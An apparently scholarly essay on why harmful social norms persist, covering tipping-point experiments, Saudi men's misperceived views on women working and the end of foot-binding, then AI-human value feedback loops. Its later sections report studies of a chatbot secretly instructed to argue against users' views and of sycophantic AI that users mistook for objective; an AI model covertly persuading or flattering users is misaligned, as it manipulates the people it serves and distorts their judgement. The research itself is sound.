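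The tipping point in this experiment is the share of people who must already have moved to green before others gain by following. It equals

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*,

where *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 40 percent of the penalty, for example, the tipping point is 30 percent. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that societies would abandon blue when the tipping point was below about 35 percent and keep it when it was higher. Six societies played under each set of conditions.

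| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43 percent | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30 percent | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23 percent | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40 percent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43 percent | 5 of 6 |
| News of preferences in other societies | 43 percent | 4 of 6 |
| Fewer members | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
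| Reward for early movers | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information on others' choices | 43 percent | 1 of 6 |

The baseline societies stayed with blue, even though their tipping point was below one half and chance deviations would therefore have favoured green in the long run. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they raised them over time, especially after paying large ones, so people who suffer from a norm can evidently help to enforce it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the participants were trying to avoid the costs of a transition.

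Instant information helped little, perhaps because would-be reformers could see immediately that nobody was following them. The poll worked much better, although it changed nobody's payoffs and would cost almost nothing to hold. Participants already knew how fast preferences were shifting, so they had good reason to think that most people would soon prefer green. But they lacked a reason to expect others to act on that preference at the same time, and the poll seems to have provided one.

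The baseline result looks like a failure by the remediability test, since a cheap arrangement would probably have corrected it. But most people who moved first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even in the societies that changed. The smaller societies changed half the time but had the lowest average earnings, because their transitions took so long. Hossain and Morgan's groups of four, which soon found the better platform, had no long-standing habit to break.

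Bad norms also last because people don't know what others want. *'Everybody's doing it'* (Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy, 2019) found clear support for this explanation in an experiment that varied what people knew about one another's preferences. It also found that a bad norm is more likely to last when people's payoffs depend more strongly on what others do. The baseline societies in California show that knowledge alone is not always enough. This is compatible with the experiment, because people need both to know what others want and to expect them to act on it.

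### What Saudi men thought other men believed

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately hold one opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found it among young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. They brought together 500 men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of thirty from the same area, where the average participant knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though they could earn money for a good guess.

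The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose a gift card or free registration for his wife with a job-matching service. Of the men who were not told the figure, 23 percent chose the service, compared with 32 percent of those who were. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men again. Among the men who had not received the information, 6 percent said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1 percent said their wives had been interviewed for one. Among the men who had received it, the figures were about 16 and 6 percent. More of these men's wives also had jobs, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The men who had received the information also still had more accurate beliefs about their neighbours.

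The men's answers seem to have been sincere. To check whether they were only giving the researchers a respectable answer, the team surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and let half of them answer without revealing their opinion. These men saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with. Some of the lists included the statement about women's work, and comparing the average counts with and without it showed that about 80 percent agreed with it, compared with 82 percent of those asked directly. The misperception may also have been several years old, because 77 percent of Saudi men had given a similar answer in a 2010–2011 survey.

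A man can agree that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimate but found a very different pattern on questions about how women's work affects the family. The original result is therefore good evidence that men misjudged one another's views on whether women should be allowed to work, but weaker evidence that they misjudged one another's views on everything that keeps women at home.

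A Saudi survey company also tested the information on about 300 women looking for work. It offered them a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a random group that 82 percent of young married men supported women's work outside the home. The share choosing the malls rose from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up for that work from 15 to 26 percent.

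The case is encouraging for Liebowitz and Margolis in one respect, because the company had a private reason to correct the false belief, since doing so made recruiting easier. But it could not charge other employers who later hired the same women, or neighbours who heard the news from them. No employer seems to have corrected the belief on a large scale before the researchers arrived. An anonymous survey was enough to reveal the misperception, so it is generous to call the earlier loss second-degree on the grounds that nobody knew about it. Most men reported that they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who often discussed it had much more accurate beliefs.

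### How foot-binding ended

Chinese foot-binding lasted for about a thousand years and then disappeared, in most places, within a generation. Mothers bent a young girl's smaller toes under her foot and wrapped it tightly to stop it growing. The binding was extremely painful for years and could cause infection, gangrene or death. The practice seems to have begun among dancers at the imperial court and spread to most of the population. The Manchu rulers issued edicts to abolish it in 1665 and 1847, but both failed.

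*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. In his view, it began as a way for emperors to control their concubines, and other families copied it as they competed to marry their daughters into higher ranks. Eventually parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed that respectable men would not marry them otherwise. Ordinary men did not benefit, since binding made their wives less healthy and less able to work, but a family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried.

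In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94 percent in 1899 to zero in 1919, according to figures Mackie takes from the sociologist Sidney Gamble.

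Mackie uses a diagram to explain why the pledges succeeded, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Let *p* be the share of families who leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose binding is worth 4 + 2*p* to a family, because bound feet are more of an advantage when fewer girls have them, and natural feet are worth 10*p*. A family acting alone should stop binding only if more than half of the others have stopped. But if 40 percent of families formed an association and stopped together, each member would get 10 × 0.4, or 4, the same as when everyone practised binding. Members of any larger association would be better off than that.

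The societies also taught people about the harm of binding and told them that the rest of the world managed without it. Suppose this lowers the value of binding by 1 and raises the value of natural feet by 1. The tipping point then falls from 50 percent to 25 percent. An association that includes 40 percent of families is already past it, so the rest have a reason to follow.

Mackie says that any temptation to break the pledge disappears once the association is large enough to benefit its members, but in his diagram it disappears only at the tipping point. In the example before the campaign, a member of a 40 percent association would get 4.8 by secretly going back to binding and 4 by keeping the promise. The associations must therefore have depended on the shame of breaking a public promise, at least until their teaching took effect.

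Mackie proposed pledges as a way to end infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting. He cites a 1980 survey of Somali students in which 60 percent of the women wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66 percent planned to have it done to their daughters. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal had devised the same kind of pledge without knowing of his article, that it had succeeded in Malicounda, and that other villages were taking it up. This supports his account of how pledges can end a convention, but it doesn't show that they ended foot-binding.

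### Thread and marriage

Based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in rural China, the anthropologists Bossen and Gates argue instead in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still to spin, weave and do other handwork that their families needed, and that it ended when factory-made cloth and imports made this work worthless. Bossen told CNN (2017) that seeing bound women as idle sexual trophies was a "grave distortion of history".

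One of their interviews fits both explanations. An eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi remembered her mother saying that her feet were too big and no one would want her. Once her feet were bound, her mother made her walk home and sit down to spin. She later spun for others for money or steamed bread.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed the same interviews together with a larger set from Sichuan, more than 7,000 in all. Girls who made handicrafts for sale had about 1.6 times the odds of having their feet bound, after adjusting for birth year, county, family wealth and other factors. The link was strong in Sichuan but less certain in the other provinces. Two thirds of the women who answered the question had heard as girls of a ban on binding, but this made no difference to whether their own feet had been bound. The paper also cites earlier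 research which found that, for most women in the early twentieth century, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or how well-off a family they married into. Women went on believing that it did, even as the practice was ending.

This last finding is a problem for Mackie, because if the practice depended on expectations about marriage, those expectations should have changed when it ended. The evidence about bans is less damaging, because hearing about a ban is very different from joining neighbours in a pledge. Mackie had seen some of Gates's results before his article was published, including her finding that hardly any of the women reported direct contact with the campaigns. He replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. That is possible, but it makes his explanation much harder to test.

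The labour explanation has weak points too. On average, the women had their feet bound about six years before they learned to spin, although they may have done other handwork in between. Among the 137 women with good enough records, those with bound feet had spun no more per day than the others. A mother's bound feet also predicted her daughter's much better than the daughter's work for sale did, as one would expect of a custom that mothers pass on. In the countryside, the timing still favours the labour explanation, because binding seems to have ended at different times in different counties as roads, railways and waterways brought in cheap factory thread. Quartz's *Chinese footbinding was about work, not sex* reports a separate study that found binding was more common where the land suited cotton.

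In the coastal cities, factories and reform societies arrived at about the same time, and nobody ran surveys that could separate their effects. Pledges may well have mattered among the urban families who joined the societies, but most villagers probably stopped for economic reasons.

### Worse for whom?

The dispute over QWERTY was largely about whether it was worse than the alternatives, and the dispute over foot-binding raises the same question. In Mackie's account, nearly every family would have been better off if all had stopped together. A promise to stop together needs no new technology, so a remedy was arguably available for centuries before anyone used it. That would make foot-binding a lasting third-degree failure, or at best a second-degree one if people could not have known they could do without it.

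In Bossen and Gates's account, the household gained from footbinding for as long as it could sell or use what its daughters made. The girl bore most of the harm, so counting only household income could make it look as if the practice was efficient and ended when it no longer was. Suppose binding was worth 30 to the household in extra work and did the girl 100 worth of harm through pain and disability. Stopping would then bring a net social gain of 70. But the mother usually made the decision, and a child of five could not pay her 30 to change her mind. Footbinding therefore seems to fall under Liebowitz and Margolis's exception for arrangements in which people cannot make voluntary, enforceable exchanges.

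On either account, the loss lasted because nobody could profit from ending it. If binding was a marriage convention, a reformer could not charge families for a better one. If it was a way of making girls work, the girls would have benefited most from ending it, but they had nothing to offer. Missionaries and reformers acted anyway, for religious and political reasons, so a remedy doesn't always require a profit. But they could succeed only if their remedy fit the cause. A pledge would have cost a poor household the income from its daughter's spinning, while cheap factory cloth would not have reassured parents who feared that she would never marry. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips make a similar point about current campaigns against genital cutting, some of which assume that campaigning ended foot-binding. They recommend investigating whether families also have an economic reason to continue.

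## Values formed with AI, and what would make them inferior

Customs such as foot-binding spread because people copied and judged one another. Values can now also spread through a feedback loop between people and AI systems, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) describe in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. Developers train a model on data that people have produced. The model's answers favour some priorities over others, whether or not anyone intended this, and some users adopt those priorities in their own decisions. The users' later writing and behaviour reflect these priorities, and developers train the next model on that data.

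For example, suppose many people ask an assistant whether to take a better-paid job far from their parents, and it writes slightly more about the career than about the parents. If some users come to care more about careers as a result, the next model will learn from their messages to stress careers too. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not break this loop, because the users' own values have changed.

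Text that people write with AI help may not reflect their views accurately. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI thought the writers more opinionated and more positive when they had used it. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. A model trained on such text could pick up stronger opinions than the writers hold.

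### Models of the loop

Qiu and colleagues model a group of people estimating an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports an overall opinion to an AI system, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice and report back with more confidence than they should.

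How much this matters depends on trust. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ<sub>1</sub> the weight the AI gives to each user's report, and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight each user gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth when

(*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

Suppose 100 users each start with one unit of evidence. The AI gives each user's evidence a weight of 0.2, and each user gives the AI's total the same weight. The AI then counts 100 × 0.2, or 20 units, and each user takes back a fifth of that, or 4 units. The next round trip turns those 4 units into 16. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so the repeated counting of early ones soon outweighs them. With weights of 0.05, the AI counts 5 units and each user takes back 0.25, so the repeated evidence shrinks with each round trip and the group finds the right answer.

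Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because with 100 users it requires only weights above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence as if each user had provided new evidence. If it gave all 100 reports combined no more weight than one person's, λ<sub>1</sub> would be 0.01, and the condition would hold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also deals with beliefs that are true or false, so it might help explain how people come to share a value, but not whether they would be worse off for it.

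They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority", played by the same model, read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that language models can behave as the theory predicts when they are told how far to trust an authority and get no new evidence, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

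Tomašev and colleagues model values directly. Each person has a personal assistant, and four things change the person's values: chance, the values of their neighbours, experience of their surroundings, and the assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates this picture gradually, so it always holds a slightly outdated version of its user and pulls the user back toward it. At any time, some set of values works best in current conditions. If these best values drift at a steady speed *v*, a person's own values end up trailing them by

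*v*(*p* + *u*)/(*uw*),

where *p* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast it updates, and *w* is how fast the person learns from experience. In the main simulations, *p* and *u* are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05. With a drift of 0.002 per step, the person trails by 0.08, twice as far as without an assistant. In an extension, the assistant also filters what its user learns about the world. If it accounts for half of what the user learns from, the gap grows to 0.18.

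A separate theorem concerns groups with different best values in unchanging conditions. If people give enough weight to their neighbours relative to their own experience, everyone ends up at the average of the groups' best values, which may suit most or all of the groups badly. Suppose two equal groups have best values of +1 and −1. If social pull and learning are both 0.05, the groups settle at +0.33 and −0.33, and as the social pull grows, both approach zero.

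The assistants do not affect this result. Once conditions stop changing, each assistant comes to match its user and stops influencing them. AI does, however, contribute to a consensus in two extensions of the model. In one, the assistants also learn from each other, so they grow more alike and bring their users' values closer together, even when the users have no contact. In the other, developers give every assistant the same fixed values. If those values lie at zero and the assistants weigh them as heavily as their users' own, then with the same settings, even two groups that never meet would settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

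Tomašev and colleagues describe the risk as value lock-in, but their basic model has only one resting point for any given set of conditions. People end up there wherever they start, so the outcome isn't path dependent in David's sense. The model describes a delay, which could still do a lot of harm if conditions changed quickly. Several resting points become possible only in an extension where people ignore anyone whose values are too different from their own.

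The loop can also undermine itself. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet in pairs and either cooperate or cheat, each acting through an AI agent. Some are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. An agent that cannot cheat makes its user's promise to cooperate credible, which can produce cooperation where there would otherwise be none. But selfish people can exploit such users, earn more and become more common. Eventually nobody wants an agent that cannot cheat, and fewer cooperative people remain than before. This need not happen if people can refuse to deal with users whose agents can cheat.

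Developers might be able to steer the loop. In the formal model of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), carefully designed reference data keep every protected class above a chosen minimum while the AI and its users' preferences change together. Developers would still have to decide which outcome to aim for.

### What chat records show

All these results follow from assumptions rather than observations of real users. To study real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts people wrote about, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and picked out the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

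Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch of the tree that contains both concepts in a randomly chosen pair. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if that branch is typically the whole tree, 0.5 if it typically contains a thousand concepts, and 0 if the two concepts are identical.

The analysis covers three dates on which the site replaced a version of a GPT model with a newer one. Each time, the diversity of users' value-related concepts turned downward, and Qiu and colleagues describe the losses as sustained. Because most other influences change gradually, they treat a sharp turn at the switch as a sign that the new version was responsible. Over the whole year, however, value-related diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

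A new version might attract different users, or the same users might bring different tasks to it. To check for the first, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. All six of their measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). They write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

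A change of users is a serious possibility. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. The habits of users as a group changed about three times as much as those of individuals, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. They also found that WildChat over-represents expert, heavy users and contains many automated requests, though Qiu and colleagues had removed most of those requests. Hicke and Tomlinson studied tasks and writing style rather than values, so their results don't refute the finding, but they make the individual-level test, where the evidence is weakest, more important.

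Even a real fall in diversity would not show that values had converged, because people can write about fewer moral topics and still disagree about them as much as before. The data also cannot show whether the newer versions learned from people the older versions had influenced, as the loop requires.

Researchers also disagree about how similar the models' own answers are. One study asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this example and argues that changing the prompt is enough to bring back variety without retraining the models.

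### How far AI moves people, and for how long

There is much better evidence that AI can influence people, at least briefly. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and almost never when it matched.

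*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar effects in writing about public issues. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about such issues, some with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Those users' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

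In experiments like these, everyone is sure to see the persuasive material. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some voters' chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other voters used the chatbot without this instruction, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

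Both kinds of persuasion concerned a single policy, but *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, then filled in a standard questionnaire about their own priorities. Before writing in the second round, most participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed, AI-written text. The chatbots were instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any value.

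The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Study | Contact with AI | Effect | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | – |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | – |
| Velez and colleagues, side experiment | Set task of discussing social media with a chatbot that favoured it | 0.168 | 0.101 after three weeks |
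| Rahman and colleagues | Discussion of a dilemma, with no recommendation | 0.37 to 0.51 | near zero by the next dilemma |

If people had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved about 21 percent of them and the hidden persuasion about 1 percent. One reason for the difference is that the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. A passing remark also seems to persuade people much less than a long argument does. Adjusting for exposure raised the estimate only to 0.068, and people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded.

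In the experiment on values, all three chatbots moved people in the same direction, toward ambition and independence and away from tradition and duties to others. Because the comparison group had also read AI-written text, the difference must come from the conversation. But the shift had almost vanished by the next dilemma, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike. They also describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot trying to change people's moral judgements had effects lasting two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

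A value default could matter more than the small effect of hidden persuasion suggests. An argument about basic income needs a relevant conversation, but a habit of stressing personal ambition can affect advice about work, marriage, money or children, and users may not notice it because it isn't presented as an argument. However, the one experiment that resembles such a default found an effect that faded within a single task. It would be useful to know what happens when users get the same slight push every day for a year.

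People may also push back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that two prominent accounts of gradual harm from AI include only feedback that strengthens the trend. People often resist influence that seems to threaten their freedom, they organise against technologies they dislike, and their governments regulate AI very differently. Velez and colleagues found that people exposed to hidden persuasion rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than others did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that culturally diverse models, varied prompts and distrust of algorithms could weaken the loop.

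### When people's preferences change with the arrangement

Suppose the loop did produce a lasting value equilibrium. The remediability test compares what people would gain and lose by leaving it, judged by their present preferences. This works well enough for keyboards, because someone who learns a new layout still wants to type quickly, but less well when the change alters what people want.

Two hypothetical societies have 100 people each. In one, people and their assistants put ambition first, and in the other they put family duties first. Everyone would pay 10 to keep the values they grew up with. Moving either society to the other's values would therefore cost its members 1,000, plus the expense of organising the move, and none of them would gain. Neither society has a remediable failure, and the test gives no way to rank them.

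The verdict can also depend on when someone makes the calculation. Suppose a government moved the ambitious society to family values, at a cost of 300. The change was a loss of 1,300 by the members' old values. Once they have adopted the new values, each would pay 10 not to go back, so the change was a gain of 700 by those values.

Economists and philosophers knew of this problem long before chatbots. The economist Herbert Gintis argued in the 1970s that institutions help shape what people want, so people's satisfaction with an institution is poor evidence that it is good. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people may be content with an arrangement only because they have no alternative, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster did not treat every change of preference as suspect. He distinguished people whose wants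 shrink without their noticing from those who learn by trying both options or deliberately train themselves to want less.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in work that began in 1971, looked for a way to rank states that would hold even when people's tastes changed. He asked whether people could get from one state to another by small steps, each of which they would approve by the tastes they had at the time. Suppose two ways of life are ten steps apart. Each step toward the second brings a benefit of 2, while the discomfort of unfamiliar ways is 1 for a single step but 100 for all ten at once. People would refuse to take all ten steps at once, because the discomfort of 100 exceeds the benefit of 20. But they would accept each step if they had time to get used to the last one, and they would never accept a step back. The second way of life therefore ranks higher.

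This method cannot rank the ambitious and family-minded societies if nobody in either would want to take the first step toward the other. Another problem is that it would justify any drift in values that an AI assistant brought about through small, agreeable steps, wherever the drift led.

### Four standards for inferior values

Ranking the two societies requires a standard other than people's current preferences. The most natural candidate is what they would prefer if they were fully informed, an idea that the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed in different ways. Suppose that 80 of the ambitious society's 100 members, if fully informed about both ways of life, would pay 20 each to change, and the other 20 members would pay 10 each to stay. The change would be worth 1,600 minus 200, or 1,400. If organising it cost less than that, the society would have a remediable failure.

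Researchers can detect this kind of failure fairly easily when people are mistaken about a fact. The Saudi men who had underestimated their neighbours' support for women working behaved differently once they knew the true figure. The failure is harder to detect when people don't know what another way of life is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which Tomašev and colleagues cite, that some experiences change the person who has them, and that nobody can fully know in advance what those experiences will be like.

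Even people who have lived in both societies may prefer the second only because they have grown used to it. A fairer test would compare people who moved in opposite directions. If both groups preferred the family-minded society, that would be good evidence in its favour. If each group preferred the society it had moved to, the standard could not be used to rank one above the other. People are also unlikely to be fully informed if they get most of their information from an assistant with the default in question.

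Another option is to judge a shift in values by the values people held before AI influenced them. The shift then counts as a loss if people would have paid beforehand to avoid it, and the loss was remediable if preventing it would have cost less than they would have paid. Researchers can test for such shifts by experiment. Velez and colleagues, for instance, recorded people's views in advance and kept a comparison group whose chatbot had no hidden instruction. But this method requires recording people's values before AI influences them, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno question whether any human behaviour is still free of that influence.

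The more basic weakness of this standard is that values can change without getting worse. A slaveholding society that came to reject slavery might have declined if judged by its earlier values. The standard also doesn't help with the two imaginary societies, whose members grew up with their values and have no earlier ones to judge them by.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which Tomašev and colleagues also cite, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting and combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. In the case where the government changed a society's values at a cost of 300, the earlier selves would value the change at −1,000 and the later ones at +1,000. With equal weights, these cancel out and only the cost remains, so the change was a mistake. If the later selves get two thirds of the weight, the change is worth 333, slightly more than its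 cost. Whether the change was a mistake therefore depends on the weights, and observing people's behaviour cannot settle what those should be.

A more practical standard uses aims that both societies share, such as good health. Suppose the ambitious society's long working hours make its members ill, and each of them would put the harm at 15 if they knew about it. That is more than the 10 they would pay to keep their values, so changing would be worth 5 to each person, or 500 in total. If organising the change cost less than 500, even people who prize ambition would have to accept that there was a failure. An insurer, a public health agency or anyone else with good health statistics for both societies could detect it.

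This standard has limits. If the members already knew about the illness, the 10 they would pay to stay would reflect it, and there might be no failure. Shorter hours might also solve the problem without changing anyone's values. People who agree that health and success both matter can still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and an AI system might alter this kind of priority.

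Tomašev and colleagues use a similar standard when they assess a person's values by how well those values suit current conditions. They acknowledge that conditions can worsen, for instance if human rights erode, and that keeping older values might then protect people.

The remaining standard is moral and doesn't depend on what either society wants. By this standard, a value equilibrium could be inferior even if everyone in it were content and would remain so with full information. This matters most for people who have adapted to mistreatment. A woman who grew up to approve of foot-binding had still suffered pain from it, and a calculation based only on her adult preferences might leave that pain out.

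*Position* (2026) applies a standard of this kind to the design of AI, arguing that AI aligned with people's preferences reinforces a society's values even when they are bad, while AI held to a moral minimum, or floor, tends to unsettle them. The first claim is persuasive because a system that has learned a society's preferences will start out agreeing with most of its members. The second depends on who sets the floor, since a mistaken one could spread the same error to many societies at once, much like the fixed set of values in Tomašev and colleagues' extension. A floor would at least leave people free to differ above it.

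One can use a moral standard to define a remediable failure only if one can weigh the moral gain against the burdens of change. Sometimes this is easy, as when a reform requires little sacrifice and spares children serious pain. In other cases, people who agree that something is wrong will still disagree about how much others should sacrifice to end it. Dissenters and outsiders may notice such a failure first, but most people inside the equilibrium would probably reject the standard itself, and no survey or experiment could prove them wrong.

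The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured illustrates the difficulty. If it became permanent, researchers could ask users whether they objected to it, and check whether those who had changed most later had worse health or fewer friends. But if the users were content and no worse off by any shared aim, researchers could show that the new values were inferior only by making a moral argument, and the users would have no reason to pay anyone to reverse the shift.

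## Whether competition between AI developers would correct bad value defaults

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can correct a firm or institution that serves them badly. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Competition works through exit. If an assistant has a bad value default, its users can move to a rival, and the developer must change the default or go on losing income. Unlike typists and Chinese families, users don't have to move together, because an assistant works just as well for someone whose friends use a different one.

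For exit to correct a bad default, five things have to be true:

1. Users notice the default.
2. They care enough about it to leave.
3. Leaving is cheap.
4. Some rival has a better default.
5. The better default earns its maker more than the bad one does.

The first three conditions need not hold for every user. Hirschman thought a firm recovers best when some customers are alert and others are inert. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, while the others keep paying and give it time to improve. A minority of demanding users could therefore protect the rest, provided the developer would earn more by winning that minority back than by keeping its default.

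### Noticing a default and caring about it

People usually see only one assistant's answer to a question, not a rival's. They may later discover that a calculation was wrong, but nothing goes visibly wrong when job advice gives slightly too much weight to ambition. In their experiment on values, Rahman and colleagues also asked the 150 people who had talked with a chatbot to rate it. The average ratings for all three chatbots were above the midpoint of every scale. The ratings did not predict how far a person's values had moved, so there is no sign that people rated a chatbot lower when it influenced them more.

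Users can notice an attempt to persuade them, as some voters in Velez and colleagues' experiment seem to have done, but flattery seems harder to recognise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often described a chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only endorsing what they had done.

Even a user who notices a bad default may put up with it, because it comes in the same product as everything else the assistant does. Someone who would pay $5 a month for a better default will stay with their present assistant if it is worth $20 a month more to them at work than its nearest rival. Switching can therefore correct only those defaults that bother users more than losing the better product would. The difference in quality among the leading assistants may be small or brief, which strengthens the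 case that competition would correct bad defaults.

### Leaving one assistant for another

The best data on switching come from firms and programmers. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks. Some releases took users mainly from competing models, while others mostly attracted new users. Apps commonly used several models at once.

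Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that the leading models and the companies that make them changed often, and that no single model dominated every use. The share of firms using more than one model rose over time. Most firms still concentrated their use on one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that firms try out several models rather than rely on several for long.

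These buyers can leave, and many do. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes changing models easy, so their behavior is little guide to that of someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year. That person's assistant may have stored details of their family, health and work, which they would have to repeat to a new one. A rival could make switching easier by offering to import the stored details, much as a sponsor makes switching easier for early adopters.

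Users' habits are harder to transfer to a competing AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. People felt increasingly well understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. This happened whether it flattered them or stayed neutral, but the increase was steeper with flattery. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, even if they had not chosen the AI initially. The researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief.

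Both studies compare AI with people, not one company's assistant with another's. A user used to flattery might readily switch to another assistant that flatters. In that case, the habit wouldn't stop the user from switching, but it also wouldn't give developers an incentive to offer an assistant that doesn't flatter.

### How alike the rivals are

Hirschman pointed out that competition can fail even when customers leave in large numbers. If every firm's product has the same fault, each firm loses dissatisfied customers to its rivals and gains theirs. No firm's income falls, and customers keep switching in the hope of finding something better.

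Several studies from 2026 suggest that AI models are fairly similar. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten American and Chinese models and found that their value profiles converged. This is the most direct measurement, but the models' answers about their own values varied moderately with the wording of the prompt, and a model's stated values do not reliably predict the advice it gives.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how similar models' answers are when the choice has little to do with values. It gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts, each of which had many equally good one-word answers. On one prompt, 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were "mustard". Assistants from the major developers that had gone through heavy post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into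 an assistant, conformed most. Conformity rose across successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but Claude's fifth generation reversed the trend.

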